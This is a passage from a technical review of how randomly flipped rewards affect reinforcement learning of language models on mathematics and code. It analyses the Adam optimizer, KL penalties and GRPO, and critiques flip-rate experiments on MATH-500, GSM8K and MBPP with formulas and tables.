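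The same arithmetic can be used to decide whether to check each response more carefully or to train on more responses. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) considers this choice for rewards with random noise that averages to zero, where a fixed budget buys either many cheap, noisy rewards or fewer accurate ones. If a checker's errors are independent each time it runs and p = 0.4, a majority vote of three checks lowers the flip rate to 0.352 and the data factor from 25 to about 11.4. Voting doesn't help with a deterministic checker, which repeats the same errors. When it does help, training needs fewer than half as many responses, but each is checked three times, so the total number of checks rises from 25 to about 34. Voting therefore saves money if generating responses is the main cost, but not if checking is.

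### Why Adam complicates the prediction

In plain gradient descent, a gradient 0.6 times as large moves the weights 0.6 times as far. This doesn't hold for Adam, which most verifiable-reward runs use. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second.

How much of the shrinkage this division hides depends on the size of the gradient's random part. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) shows that Adam's two averages can serve as running estimates of the gradient's mean and variance. If one weight's gradient has mean g and a random part with standard deviation s, the typical step is therefore about

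η · g/√(g² + s²).

The step is close to η when s is much smaller than g, whatever the size of g, but when s is much larger the step is close to ηg/s, so it shrinks in proportion to g. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) similarly describes the optimizer as using the sign of the gradient to set the direction of each step and the gradient's relative variance to set the length.

If a weight's clean mean gradient is 1, flipping rewards with probability p = 0.4 reduces it to 0.2. If the random part of the gradient stays at size s, Adam's typical step keeps 90 percent of its clean length when s is 0.1, but only 21 percent when s is 3, close to the factor 1 − 2p = 0.2. How much Adam offsets the shrinkage therefore depends on the batch size and the model, and it can differ from one weight to the next.

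Some evidence suggests that the random part of the gradient dominates in verifiable-reward training. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared Adam's running average of past gradients with each new gradient. The cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They attribute the low value in reinforcement learning to changing training data, since the model generates its own responses. Mostly random gradients would also produce a value near zero, and if that is the cause, Adam would preserve most of the slowdown.

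Mukherjee and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent, with a much larger learning rate, matched or beat AdamW (Adam with weight decay) on mathematics and code. Flipping experiments could therefore use this optimizer, whose steps are proportional to the gradient, to test the predicted ratio of speeds more cleanly. They would also have to avoid gradient-norm clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length. Rad and colleagues used both Adam and clipping, so their runs do not directly test the prediction.

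### How a KL penalty changes the endpoint

A KL penalty pulls the model back toward its reference version. Rad and colleagues add this pull to the two-answer equation:

dm/dt = −η · (J/σ̃) · m²(1 − m)² − β · m(1 − m) · [log-odds of m − log-odds of m₀].

Here β is the strength of the penalty and m₀ is the reference model's share of wrong answers. Training stops where the two terms cancel. Because J appears only in the first term, the stopping point depends on it. If J is positive, the model ends up better than the reference but not perfect. If J = 0, it returns to the reference. If J is negative, it ends up worse than the reference, though the penalty prevents a complete collapse.

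Noise then lowers final accuracy as well as speed, and more training does not recover the lost accuracy. If the reference model solves a question 30 percent of the time and η/β is 15, the equation gives a final solve rate of 94 percent with clean rewards, 85 percent at p = 0.2 and 63 percent at p = 0.4.

Reward flipping can do much more harm on hard questions. Rad and colleagues state that there is always exactly one stopping point, but they overlook that the reward term first strengthens and then weakens as m falls from 1 to 0. When the reference model is almost always wrong and the penalty is weak, there can be two stable stopping points. Suppose the reference model solves a question 1 percent of the time, again with η/β = 15. With clean rewards, training raises the solve rate to about 80 percent. At p = 0.2, the reward term is too weak at the start to overcome the penalty, and the solve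 rate stops at about 1.3 percent. There is a second stopping point near 48 percent, but a run that starts from the reference model never reaches it. In this example, a flip rate well below one half is enough to prevent almost all learning on the question.

### Predictions that experiments can check

The most direct test is to count the steps each run needs to reach a given clean accuracy and divide by the clean run's count. For Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, this ratio should stay near 1/(1 − 2p) at every accuracy level if the optimizer is plain gradient descent. For standard GRPO, the ratio should exceed that value and grow as the target accuracy rises. Comparing runs at a fixed number of steps is much less sensitive, because the 2-point difference between p = 0.1 and p = 0.2 in the GRPO table could easily be smaller than the variation between runs.

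Larger batches should help runs with flipped rewards more than clean ones, especially at p = 0.4 and above. They would also help test Hou's view that only the added variance matters. Hou predicts that a run with 30 percent flips should keep markedly less of the clean gain than the runs with 10 percent flips did. The two-answer model also predicts a smaller gain at 30 percent, so that result alone could not separate the two explanations. Their predictions differ for plain gradient descent with very large batches. If variance were the only problem, the run with 30 percent flips should learn about as fast as the clean one, whereas a smaller average gradient would still make it at least 2.5 times slower.

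At p = 0.5, repeated runs should scatter around the starting accuracy, unless another reward, such as a penalty for bad formatting, is left unflipped. Above 0.5, accuracy should fall.

Without a KL penalty, a flipped run should reach the clean run's final accuracy if it trains for longer, for any flip probability p below one half. A lasting gap would mean that at least one assumption behind "rate, not fate" had failed. With a KL penalty, the theory predicts that the flipped run will level off at a lower accuracy, so a lasting gap would not count against it.

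## Flipping experiments in mathematics

In May 2025, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 57,000 mathematics problems at six flip rates from 0 to 0.5. The model had to put its final answer in a marked box. A program extracted the answer, converted it to a standard form (for example, fractions to decimals) and compared it with the answer key. The flips were question-wise, with four responses per question.

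They used PPO without a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective should have stopped a run with flipped rewards from catching up with the clean one. They trained only the critic for the first 20 steps, and their plots end at step 150, so these cover about 130 updates of the language model.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model's accuracy started at about 5 percent and peaked at 75.85 percent with clean rewards and 72.02 percent with p = 0.4. Training with flipped rewards therefore achieved about 95 percent of the gain from clean rewards. At lower flip rates, the model learned at a similar speed to the clean run and reached comparable final accuracy. At p = 0.5, training failed, as the theory predicts, although purely random rewards have improved some Qwen models in other experiments.

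The 3.83-point gap is imprecise. Both scores are the highest points on curves that Lv and colleagues measured on the test problems, and picking the highest point favors curves that fluctuate more. With 500 problems, a score near 74 percent also has a sampling error of about 2 points.

Results were noisier on the other two tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2024 (a high-school mathematics competition). The ranking of flip rates was broadly similar, but the run with p = 0.2 reached a higher peak than the clean run. Lv and colleagues attribute this to fluctuation on difficult tests, which is plausible because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

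### A smaller Qwen model and a Llama model

Lv and colleagues repeated the sweep on two more models. Qwen-2.5-3B also reached a final accuracy comparable to its clean run at flip rates up to 0.4. It converged noticeably more slowly under noise than the 7B model did, but this comparison does not measure how much flipping slowed the 3B model.

Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards. Its accuracy fell further as the flip rate rose, reaching 0 on MATH-500 at p = 0.3. The factor 1 − 2p is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts only slower learning, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

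"Collapse" can mean different things in these runs. Lv and colleagues use the word for the 7B model at p = 0.5 without giving a final score, and a model that had only stopped learning would have stayed near 5 percent. A score of 0 on 500 problems suggests that Llama either lost the ability to produce an answer the checker could read or never acquired it, and their description fits both possibilities.

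They attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning and limit their conclusion to models with strong reasoning potential. The sweep covers only three models from two families, so it cannot separate the effect of reasoning ability from that of other differences between Qwen and Llama.

### Why the run at p = 0.4 looked fast

The simplest prediction is that training slows fivefold at p = 0.4, yet Lv and colleagues describe convergence as rapid. They do not report how many steps each run took to reach a fixed accuracy, so the explanations below are inferences.

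The clean run may have come close to its final accuracy early, so that the flipped run could catch up. If the clean run needed no more than 26 updates to get close, a run five times slower would get there within 130. At flip rates of 0.1 to 0.3, the predicted slowdown is only 1.25 to 2.5 times, which would be hard to see on a curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

Qwen models also seem to need little information from the reward to improve on MATH-500. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B repeatedly on the same eight problems. By step 170, when the training reward stopped rising, the model had gained 32.1 points on MATH-500. A run with 2,048 problems was no better on related tests at the same step. This shows that a small amount of correct feedback can be enough, but it doesn't show that learning is fast, since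 the gain took 170 steps.

The 5 percent start may partly reflect formatting. The checker accepts only an answer it can extract from the box, so a model that solves a problem but presents the answer differently gets 0. Lv and colleagues do not break down the initial errors, but results from other models show how much presentation can matter:

- Hou raised the accuracy of an untrained one-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems from 0.08 to 18.27 percent by adding three worked examples to the prompt.
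- Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, measured 54.0 percent on MATH-500 for Qwen3-4B-Base before any reinforcement learning. That model is newer than Qwen-2.5-7B but smaller.

If formatting explains much of the low start, the 95 percent figure overstates how well the flipped run did. For example, if correct formatting alone would have brought the model to 50 percent, the remaining gain would be 25.85 points with clean rewards and 22.02 points at p = 0.4, which is 85 percent as much.

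A shared habit such as boxing the answer is also easy to learn from noisy rewards, because every question pushes the model the same way. Suppose this habit separates correct from wrong responses on all questions, and 5 percent of responses show it at the start. With 128 questions per batch, four responses per question and question-wise flips at p = 0.4, the average push toward the habit is about 1.5 times as large as its random scatter, compared with about 5.5 times with clean rewards.

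In this example, Adam would offset most of the shrinkage in the gradient. By the formula for its typical step, the flipped run would move toward the habit about 85 percent as far per update as the clean run, even though its average gradient is only 20 percent as large. For skills that help on only a few questions, the average gradient is much smaller relative to the noise, so Adam would offset little of the shrinkage.

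Normalizing the advantages would have further shrunk the flipped run's expected gradient relative to the clean run's. Kang and colleagues describe dividing by the standard deviation over a whole batch as common in PPO programs. At a solve rate of 5 percent, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.22 when they are clean and 0.49 at p = 0.4, so with this division the expected gradient would start at about 9 percent of its clean size instead of 20 percent.

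The most likely explanation seems to be that accuracy reaches its ceiling early and the model learns the answer format quickly. One could test this by starting from a model that already formats its answers correctly and counting the training steps it takes to reach several accuracy levels at each flip rate.

### Whether wrong answers teach useful reasoning

Lv and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that a response with a wrong final answer can still contain good reasoning, so rewarding it by mistake does little harm and may even help. If such responses contained no good reasoning, they would expect so many mistaken rewards to lower accuracy or at least slow convergence.

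To test this idea, they trained the model without checking its answers. They chose 40 phrases that suggest careful reasoning, such as "we know that", and rewarded each appearance with 0.025, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21 percent and later declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it hit the length limit, sometimes after it had found the right answer.

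The factor 1 − 2p explains why training can succeed at p = 0.4 even if wrong responses contain nothing useful. At a solve rate of 5 percent, the expected advantage is +0.19 for a correct response and −0.01 for a wrong one. The average update therefore makes wrong responses less likely, even though they receive most of the rewards.

The same calculation applies to a way of reasoning. If responses that use it are correct 15 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent overall, their average advantage is 0.10 with clean rewards and 0.02 at p = 0.4. Training can therefore strengthen useful reasoning under noise without help from the mistaken rewards, since such reasoning is more common in correct answers.

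The failed run at p = 0.5 also counts against the idea that mistaken rewards drive the learning. Wrong responses earn a reward more often at 0.5 than at 0.4, so if rewarding their reasoning were enough, the model should have improved. The difference in average reward between correct and wrong responses disappears at 0.5.

The phrase experiment supports the narrower claim that Qwen-2.5-7B can get most of the way to its clean score by changing how it writes. Since the model can reach 70 percent on MATH-500 without anyone checking its answers, it does not need much information about correctness to reach 72. This makes the benchmark a weak measure of how much of that information gets through the noise.

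### More responses per question do not close the gap

In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested whether more computation can make up for checker errors. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They flipped each response's reward independently and separately varied the false-positive and false-negative rates from 0 to 0.5.

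They measured computation by group size and tried 8, 16 and 32 responses per question. This gave 108 combinations for each model. They trained each model once per combination, with a single pass through the questions, and scored the results with a clean checker.

Larger groups raised accuracy at all noise levels, but the gap between clean and noisy runs remained. For the final accuracy of the 1.5B model, Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted this formula, where FP and FN are the two error rates and G is the group size:

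accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565 FP + 0.577 FN − 0.936 FP² − 1.052 FN² − 1.978 FP·FN + 0.0344 log₂ G

Setting both error rates to p gives the formula's estimate for symmetric flips.

| Flip rate p | Change in accuracy from clean rewards, in points |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | +7.5 |
| 0.2 | +7.0 |
| 0.3 | −1.4 |
| 0.4 | −17.8 |
| 0.5 | −42.1 |

Going from 8 to 32 responses per question adds 6.9 points at every flip rate. By this formula, making up the loss at p = 0.4 would take about 36 times as many responses, far outside the tested range.

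The gains at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 are probably an artifact of fitting a parabola. If accuracy stays flat at low flip rates and then drops sharply, the fitted curve will bulge upward in the middle. The formula also gives larger groups the same benefit in clean and noisy runs, so it cannot be used to test the theory's prediction that they help noisy runs more.

Results in an appendix on symmetric flips, which used groups of 4 to 64 responses, are more favorable to extra computation. The 1.5B model did better with 64 responses per group at p = 0.3 than with 4 responses per group and clean rewards. For the 0.5B model, this was true even at p = 0.4. Larger groups also made the learning curves steadier, especially at high flip rates.

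### What the GSM8K gap means for "rate, not fate"

Rad and colleagues claim that noise changes only the speed of learning. Mitsuhashi and colleagues present the persistent gap as evidence that this claim has practical limits, and it is such evidence for someone with a fixed training budget. But their setup differs from the theory's in ways that would leave a gap even if the theory were correct.

Group size mostly affects how much the updates vary. With mean-centered advantages, going from 8 to 32 responses increases the expected gradient by only about 11 percent, while flipping rewards with probability p = 0.4 cuts it to a fifth of its noise-free value. Larger groups alone therefore cannot make up for steps that are too small on average.

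They also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, and the theory predicts a lasting gap when training includes such a penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove the same for their model of GRPO.

The third difference is training length. One pass through GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training questions takes about 230 steps at 32 questions per step. Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped after one pass because the training reward in preliminary runs had leveled off well before the end. If that reward was recorded after flipping, it would have changed much less than true accuracy at high flip rates, so slow progress could have looked like a plateau.

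Their learning curves show that the 1.5B model took considerably more steps to reach its final accuracy at high error rates, but they did not measure how the number of steps depends on the error rate. They also did not run the test needed to evaluate "rate, not fate", which would have no KL penalty and would continue the noisy runs for many times as long as the clean one.

### Other flip-rate tests from 2026

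Hou's runs used response-wise flips, with GRPO and groups of eight. After 60 steps, accuracy on 1,024 held-out GSM8K questions had risen from 42.3 to 51.7 percent with clean rewards and to 51.6 percent at p = 0.1. Two runs at p = 0.3 reached 48.1 and 50.1 percent, achieving 61 and 83 percent of the gain with clean rewards. Both kept more of the gain than the factor of 0.4 might suggest, but their accuracies differ by 2 points and there is only one clean run for comparison.

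Hou also used the flipped checker to pick the best of 32 answers from the untrained model. This was much more sensitive to noise than training was. Selection kept 57 percent of the possible gain at p = 0.1, 14 percent at p = 0.3 and almost nothing at p = 0.5. A single false positive can decide which answer is picked, whereas training averages over thousands of verdicts.

Kang and colleagues flipped 25 percent of rewards while training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. Both GRPO and their own method, VIMPO, lost accuracy, but VIMPO lost less. They evaluated the flipped runs after 200 steps but the clean runs after full training, so the drop in accuracy reflects both noise and shorter training.

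In runs by El Mansouri and colleagues, uncorrected flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates. Rahman and colleagues also trained on mathematics with set error rates, as did Zhu and Kang, but both groups corrupted the answer keys, so their percentages are not flip rates.

### False positives and false negatives

Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives and that accuracy falls steadily as false negatives increase. Their formula for the 1.5B model does not support the claim of a steady fall. With no false positives, it predicts that accuracy rises until the false-negative rate reaches about 0.27 and is still 2.6 points above the noise-free level at a rate of 0.5, though this rise is probably an artifact too.

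The first claim holds for only one of the two models. With one kind of error at a rate of 0.5 and none of the other, the formulas put the 1.5B model 2.3 points lower with false negatives than with false positives, but they put the 0.5B model 4.4 points lower with false positives.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (November 2026) also found false positives more harmful than false negatives. In GRPO runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged over three runs and six benchmarks was 48.4 percent with clean rewards, 47.8 percent with 10 percent false negatives and 46.8 percent with 10 percent false positives. Youden's index (J) is 0.9 in both noisy cases, so J alone cannot explain the difference between them.

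Dividing by the standard deviation could explain the disagreement, because it makes false positives shrink the gradient more than false negatives do when the solve rate is below 50 percent, and less when it is above. At a solve rate of 10 percent, a false-positive rate of 0.1 leaves about 69 percent of the clean gradient, while a false-negative rate of 0.1 leaves about 94 percent.

The GSM8K results fit this pattern. With clean rewards and eight responses per question, the fitted formulas give an accuracy of about 40 percent for the 0.5B model and 61 percent for the 1.5B model. False positives did more harm than false negatives to the 0.5B model, and the reverse was true for the 1.5B model. The differences are small and each setting was run only once, so this is a hypothesis, which could be tested by comparing the two kinds of error on questions of known difficulty.

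## Flipping experiments in code generation

Most programming questions come with several unit tests, each of which compares the program's output on a chosen input with the expected output. A code checker therefore has to combine the passes and failures into one reward, whereas a mathematics checker has only a single answer to compare.

### How unit tests become a reward

Suppose a question has K tests, and sₖ is 1 if the program passes test k and 0 if it fails. The pass rate is

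r = (1/K) · Σₖ sₖ.

A binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is r, the fraction of tests the program passes, so it gives partial credit for passing some of them.

A sample problem from Rad and colleagues shows the difference between pass-rate and binary rewards. The program must read a map of a field with some marshy squares and print the perimeter of the largest rectangular fence that avoids the marsh, or "impossible" if no fence fits. The three listed test cases have the answers 14, "impossible" and "impossible". A program that always prints "impossible" would pass two of the three, for a pass-rate reward of 0.67 and a binary reward of 0. A program that only checks whether a fence can run around the whole field would pass all three, although it would miss every smaller fence. Without further tests, its passing result would be a false positive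 in the clean reward.

The factor 1 − 2p also applies to partial credit, because the formula for the expected flipped reward holds for any r between 0 and 1. A flip changes scores near 0.5 very little, and a program that passes half its tests gets 0.5 with or without the flip.

Partial credit gives the model more feedback but doesn't necessarily lead to better programs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained the same models for 768 steps with pass-rate rewards and with binary ones. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. A seven-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached a pass@1 of 40.9 percent with pass-rate rewards and 40.6 percent with binary ones. Its pass@16 was 55.6 percent with pass-rate rewards and 57.6 percent with binary ones. Li and colleagues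 explain that the pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct, because a brute-force shortcut can pass many tests and a nearly correct program with one small bug can fail most of them.

### Training as J passes through zero

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using binary rewards, eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They flipped rewards response by response, at one rate for correct programs and another for wrong ones. Each run took 1,410 steps, or about two passes through the problems, and they ran every setting five times. They then used the clean checker to score one program for each of 594 validation problems.

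The untrained model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems. The table's last column gives the change that the two-answer GRPO equation predicts. The calculation treats the validation set as a single question with a solve rate of 12.8 percent and sets the learning rate so that the clean run gains the observed 8 points.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final pass@1 | Change, in points | Predicted change |
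| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | +8.0 (fitted) |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 | +3.7 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 | +3.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | +1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −0.4 |

With positive J, accuracy rose throughout training, and rose faster when J was higher. With J = 0 it barely moved, and with J = −0.1 it fell almost to zero. The theory predicts these three regimes only for the training questions, but here they appeared on problems the model had not trained on.

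Only the runs with J = 0 used symmetric flips, at p = 0.5. The settings with J = 0.7 and J = 0.3 have the same J as symmetric flip rates of 0.15 and 0.35, but their false positive and false negative rates are unequal. There are no results for J between 0 and 0.3, so these runs do not show how learning fades as the flip rate rises from 0.35 to 0.5.

The two settings with J = 0.3 differ by about 1.3 points, or eight problems out of 594. The model learned more when the checker rejected 70 percent of correct programs than when it accepted 70 percent of wrong ones. The equation predicts this order and roughly the right size for each gain. It is less accurate at J = 0.7, where it predicts less than half of the clean gain and the runs kept 73 percent.

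### The collapse at J = −0.1

The largest discrepancy is at J = −0.1. The checker rewarded wrong programs only ten percentage points more often than correct ones, which should have lowered accuracy by less than half a point over 1,410 steps. Instead, the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Random scatter alone is an unlikely cause, since the runs with J = 0 also had very noisy rewards and finished slightly above where they started.

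Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model writes longer responses. Some of these hit the 4,000-token limit and get a reward of zero, and the researchers count them as additional false negatives. But a response that stops before its program is complete is wrong, so zero is the correct reward. A reward of zero is also below the average of about 0.59, so it should discourage long responses.

Another possibility is that failing is easier to learn than solving. A response without usable code fails on every question, so training on any question reinforces that habit. The two-answer equation leaves this out because it treats each question separately. One could test the idea by sorting the failed responses into those with no runnable program and those with a plausible but wrong one. If the idea is correct, performance should fall much faster just above p = 0.5 than it rises just below.

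### How far the noisy runs fell short

None of the noisy runs reached 20.8 percent within the 1,410 steps. The runs with J = 0.7 ended 2.2 points short, and those with J = 0.3 ended 4.8 and 6.2 points short.

This does not contradict "rate, not fate", because the clean score is not an endpoint either. Accuracy was still low when training stopped and could rise much further under the theory. The two-answer equation predicts that the runs with J = 0.3 would need about 2,750 steps to reach 20.8 percent if all the errors were false negatives, and 5,500 if all were false positives. Continuing these runs would directly test the claim.

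### A finer sweep on easier problems

Plesner and colleagues tested more flip rates on MBPP, a set of short, mostly basic Python exercises. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems using GRPO, with 16 responses per question and no KL penalty, and evaluated it on 90 other problems. They flipped rewards question-wise and redrew the flips on every pass.

In the April 2026 version of their paper, they concluded that training tolerates up to 15 percent noise with no significant performance loss. The September 2026 revision, which has more runs (37 in total), reports how close the noisy runs came to the clean ones but no longer presents this result as a general tolerance threshold.

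The revision also adds the average clean validation reward at two fixed steps, 239 and 259, which is a fairer measure than each run's best score. The table shows this late-training reward, where a perfect score is 1.

| Flip rate p | 1 − 2p | Runs | Late-training reward | Difference from clean, in points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
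| 0.10 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 | −3.5 to +0.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average reward stayed within 1 point of the clean runs up to p = 0.2 and within about 2 points at p = 0.3. It was 8.4 points lower at p = 0.4 and less than half the clean value at p = 0.5.

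Late-training rewards varied widely across the four runs at p = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.339, compared with 0.014 for the clean runs. The runs' best evaluations up to step 259 averaged 0.599, but their average at step 259 was 0.347, so at least some runs improved and then got much worse. The theory predicts this kind of variation, but Plesner and colleagues did not flip the penalty for missing code, so the total reward still favored some responses over others.

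### What the confidence intervals allow

At p = 0.2, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the data are compatible with no loss. The interval at p = 0.05 is wider because it rests on only three runs. It is not evidence that 5 percent noise does more damage than 20 percent.

In the row for p = 0.5, the average loss was large, at 53.5 points, but not statistically significant, because the four runs varied so much that the interval just includes zero. The interval's lower end, a loss of 107.3 points, is impossible. It arises because the method assumes that the averages follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for four such different runs.

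The interval excludes zero only at p = 0.4, where the true loss could plausibly be from 4 to 13 points.

Estimating the difference to within 1 point would take about 15 runs at each rate, if runs vary as much as they did at flip rates of 0 and 0.2. The intervals cover only the variation between training runs. All runs used the same 90 validation problems, each worth 1.1 points, so another set of problems could give a different loss.

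Changes to ordinary training settings can matter as much as a high flip rate. In an earlier comparison with clean rewards, Plesner and colleagues lowered top-p, a sampling setting that excludes the least likely tokens, from 1.00 to 0.95. The best validation reward fell about 7 points for Qwen3 8B, from 0.901 to 0.829, and about 9 points for GLM4 9B. A difference of 1 or 2 points from flipping is small by comparison, and a tolerance measured with one set of training settings may not hold under different settings.

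### Why the loss grows more slowly than 1 − 2p shrinks

The measured final reward fell by only about 1 percent at p = 0.1 and 2 percent at p = 0.3, and declined steeply only above p = 0.3. If it were proportional to 1 − 2p, it would have fallen by 20 percent at p = 0.1 and 60 percent at p = 0.3.

As in the mathematics runs, the flipped runs may have had time to catch up. The clean runs were already close to their best, averaging 0.884 at step 259, down from an average peak of 0.900.

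According to the two-answer equation, going from 50 to 90 percent correct takes 3 times as many steps at p = 0.3 as with clean rewards, and 6.2 times as many at p = 0.4. If the clean run came near its best after between 42 and 86 steps, a run at p = 0.3 would catch up by step 259, but a run at p = 0.4 would not. Some runs improved after step 259, but that alone doesn't show that the runs at p = 0.4 would have closed the gap.

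At J = 0.7, Rad and colleagues' runs lost 2.2 of the 8 points that clean training gained. Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.5 points at p = 0.15, which gives the same J. Much of this difference is probably because Rad and colleagues stopped training when the model was still solving only about a fifth of the problems, so a slower run had no time to catch up. But the experiments also differ in the model, the group size, the type of flip and the number of passes through the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training length.

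Random variation in how many questions are flipped per update could also make the decline steeper. If the batch size of 96 in the training settings counts responses, each update covers only six questions. If all six would push the model equally far in the same direction with clean rewards, question-wise flips would make the wrong pushes outnumber the right ones in 1.7 percent of updates at p = 0.2, 7 percent at p = 0.3 and 18 percent at p = 0.4. Repeating the run at p = 0.4 with more questions per update would help separate this effect from the slower average progress.

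### Whether some noise helps

In the April version, Plesner and colleagues suggested that moderate noise might improve training by keeping the model from settling too early on a poor solution. They illustrated this with the Ackley function, a standard test surface with many shallow dips around one deepest point. Without noise, their optimizer got stuck near its starting points. With moderate noise it moved closer to the deepest point, and with strong noise it did worse again.

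The revised version no longer presents this as evidence about language models. The illustration added random amounts to the rewards instead of inverting them, and it had no separate test data, so it could not show that noise prevents overfitting. The MBPP runs also show no benefit from noise, since every noisy setting had a lower average reward late in training than the clean runs.

### Other models

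The additional runs changed one of the April results. In the original comparison, Qwen3 8B had a best reward of 0.769 at p = 0.4 and the smaller Qwen3 4B had 0.804, which made the smaller model look more robust at that flip rate. After Plesner and colleagues added more runs of the larger model, its average rose to about 0.817, above the smaller model's score. They did not expand the Qwen3 4B runs in the same way and now draw no conclusion about model size.

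GLM4 9B, from a different model family, reached a best reward of 0.905 with clean rewards, about the same as Qwen3 8B. Both models' responses got shorter during training, and the decline at p = 0.1 was similar to that in the clean runs. Early responses were often long and repetitive, and some hit the token limit before giving an answer. Part of the improvement on MBPP may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit, which, like boxing an answer, should be easy to learn from noisy rewards. Plesner and colleagues did not measure how many responses were cut off, so the size of this effect is unknown.

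Llama 3.1 8B reached a best reward of 0.658 with clean rewards. With flips, its best rewards ranged from 0.643 at p = 0.2 to 0.678 at p = 0.05, but did not fall steadily as the flip rate rose. Each noisy setting had only one run, so the higher score at p = 0.05 is not evidence that noise helped. Final scores, with and without noise, were well below the best ones.

Lv and colleagues found that the same Llama model dropped to 0 on MATH-500 at p = 0.3. The MBPP runs suggest that Llama models do not always break down under moderate noise. The two experiments used different algorithms, tasks and answer formats, any of which could explain the different results.

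### A small check on science questions

Plesner and colleagues also trained on GPQA, the graduate-level science test that Lv and colleagues had used only for evaluation. A program extracted the chosen letter from each response and compared it with the answer key. For these runs, they replaced GRPO with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant that applies clipping to whole responses, because GSPO made training more stable.

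The April version counted this as a second domain, alongside programming, that supported its conclusions. The revised version calls it a preliminary check. Both the task and the algorithm changed, so any difference from the MBPP results could come from either.

Multiple-choice questions also weaken the link between the reward and good reasoning. With four options, even a perfect answer key rewards a quarter of random guesses. If sound reasoning always leads to the right option and every other response is a random guess, the clean reward has a J of 0.75 as a measure of sound reasoning. Flipping at p = 0.2 reduces J to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

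## Flipping single responses, whole questions or single unit tests

Two experiments that both flip 10 percent of rewards can give GRPO different training signals if one flips the rewards of single responses and the other flips those of a whole group together. This is because GRPO compares the responses in a group with one another. Each response's expected reward is p + (1 − 2p)r in both experiments, where p is the probability of a flip and r is the reward before flipping (0 or 1).

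### Question-wise flips keep or reverse a whole comparison

Write A for the list of a group's clean advantages. Let Z be 1 if the random draw flips the question and 0 if it does not. A flip reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged, so training receives

Ã = (1 − 2Z)A,

which is A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p. The mean is

E[Ã] = (1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

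The multiplier 1 − 2Z is always 1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and its variance is 1 − (1 − 2p)² = 4p(1 − p). All responses in the group have the same multiplier, so the advantages of responses i and j have covariance 4p(1 − p)AᵢAⱼ. Written as a matrix for the whole group, this is

Cov(Ã) = 4p(1 − p)AAᵀ.

At p = 0.1, the mean is 0.8A and the covariance is 0.36AAᵀ. Because AAᵀ has rank one, the noise varies the advantages only along A. It can reverse the ranking of the responses but not change it in any other way, so two correct responses always receive the same advantage. If all responses are correct or all are wrong, A is zero and the group gives no update, with or without a flip.

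Plesner and colleagues, who derived this distribution, describe two exceptions. One is their penalty of −0.25 for a response without a code block, which they never flip. Suppose four responses have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −0.25. A flip changes them to 0, 1, 1 and −0.25. The response without code ranks last in both cases, so training discourages it at any flip rate, even p = 0.5.

Clipping is the other exception. In these runs, a token with a positive advantage gets no further upward push once its probability ratio passes 1.28. At a ratio of 1.4, for example, a clean reward has no effect on the token, but a flip makes the advantage negative, and clipping does not stop the resulting downward push. Averaged over the flips, the objective therefore pulls the ratio back toward the limit, even at p = 0.5, where the average push inside the limits is zero.

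### Response-wise flips turn unanimous groups into noise

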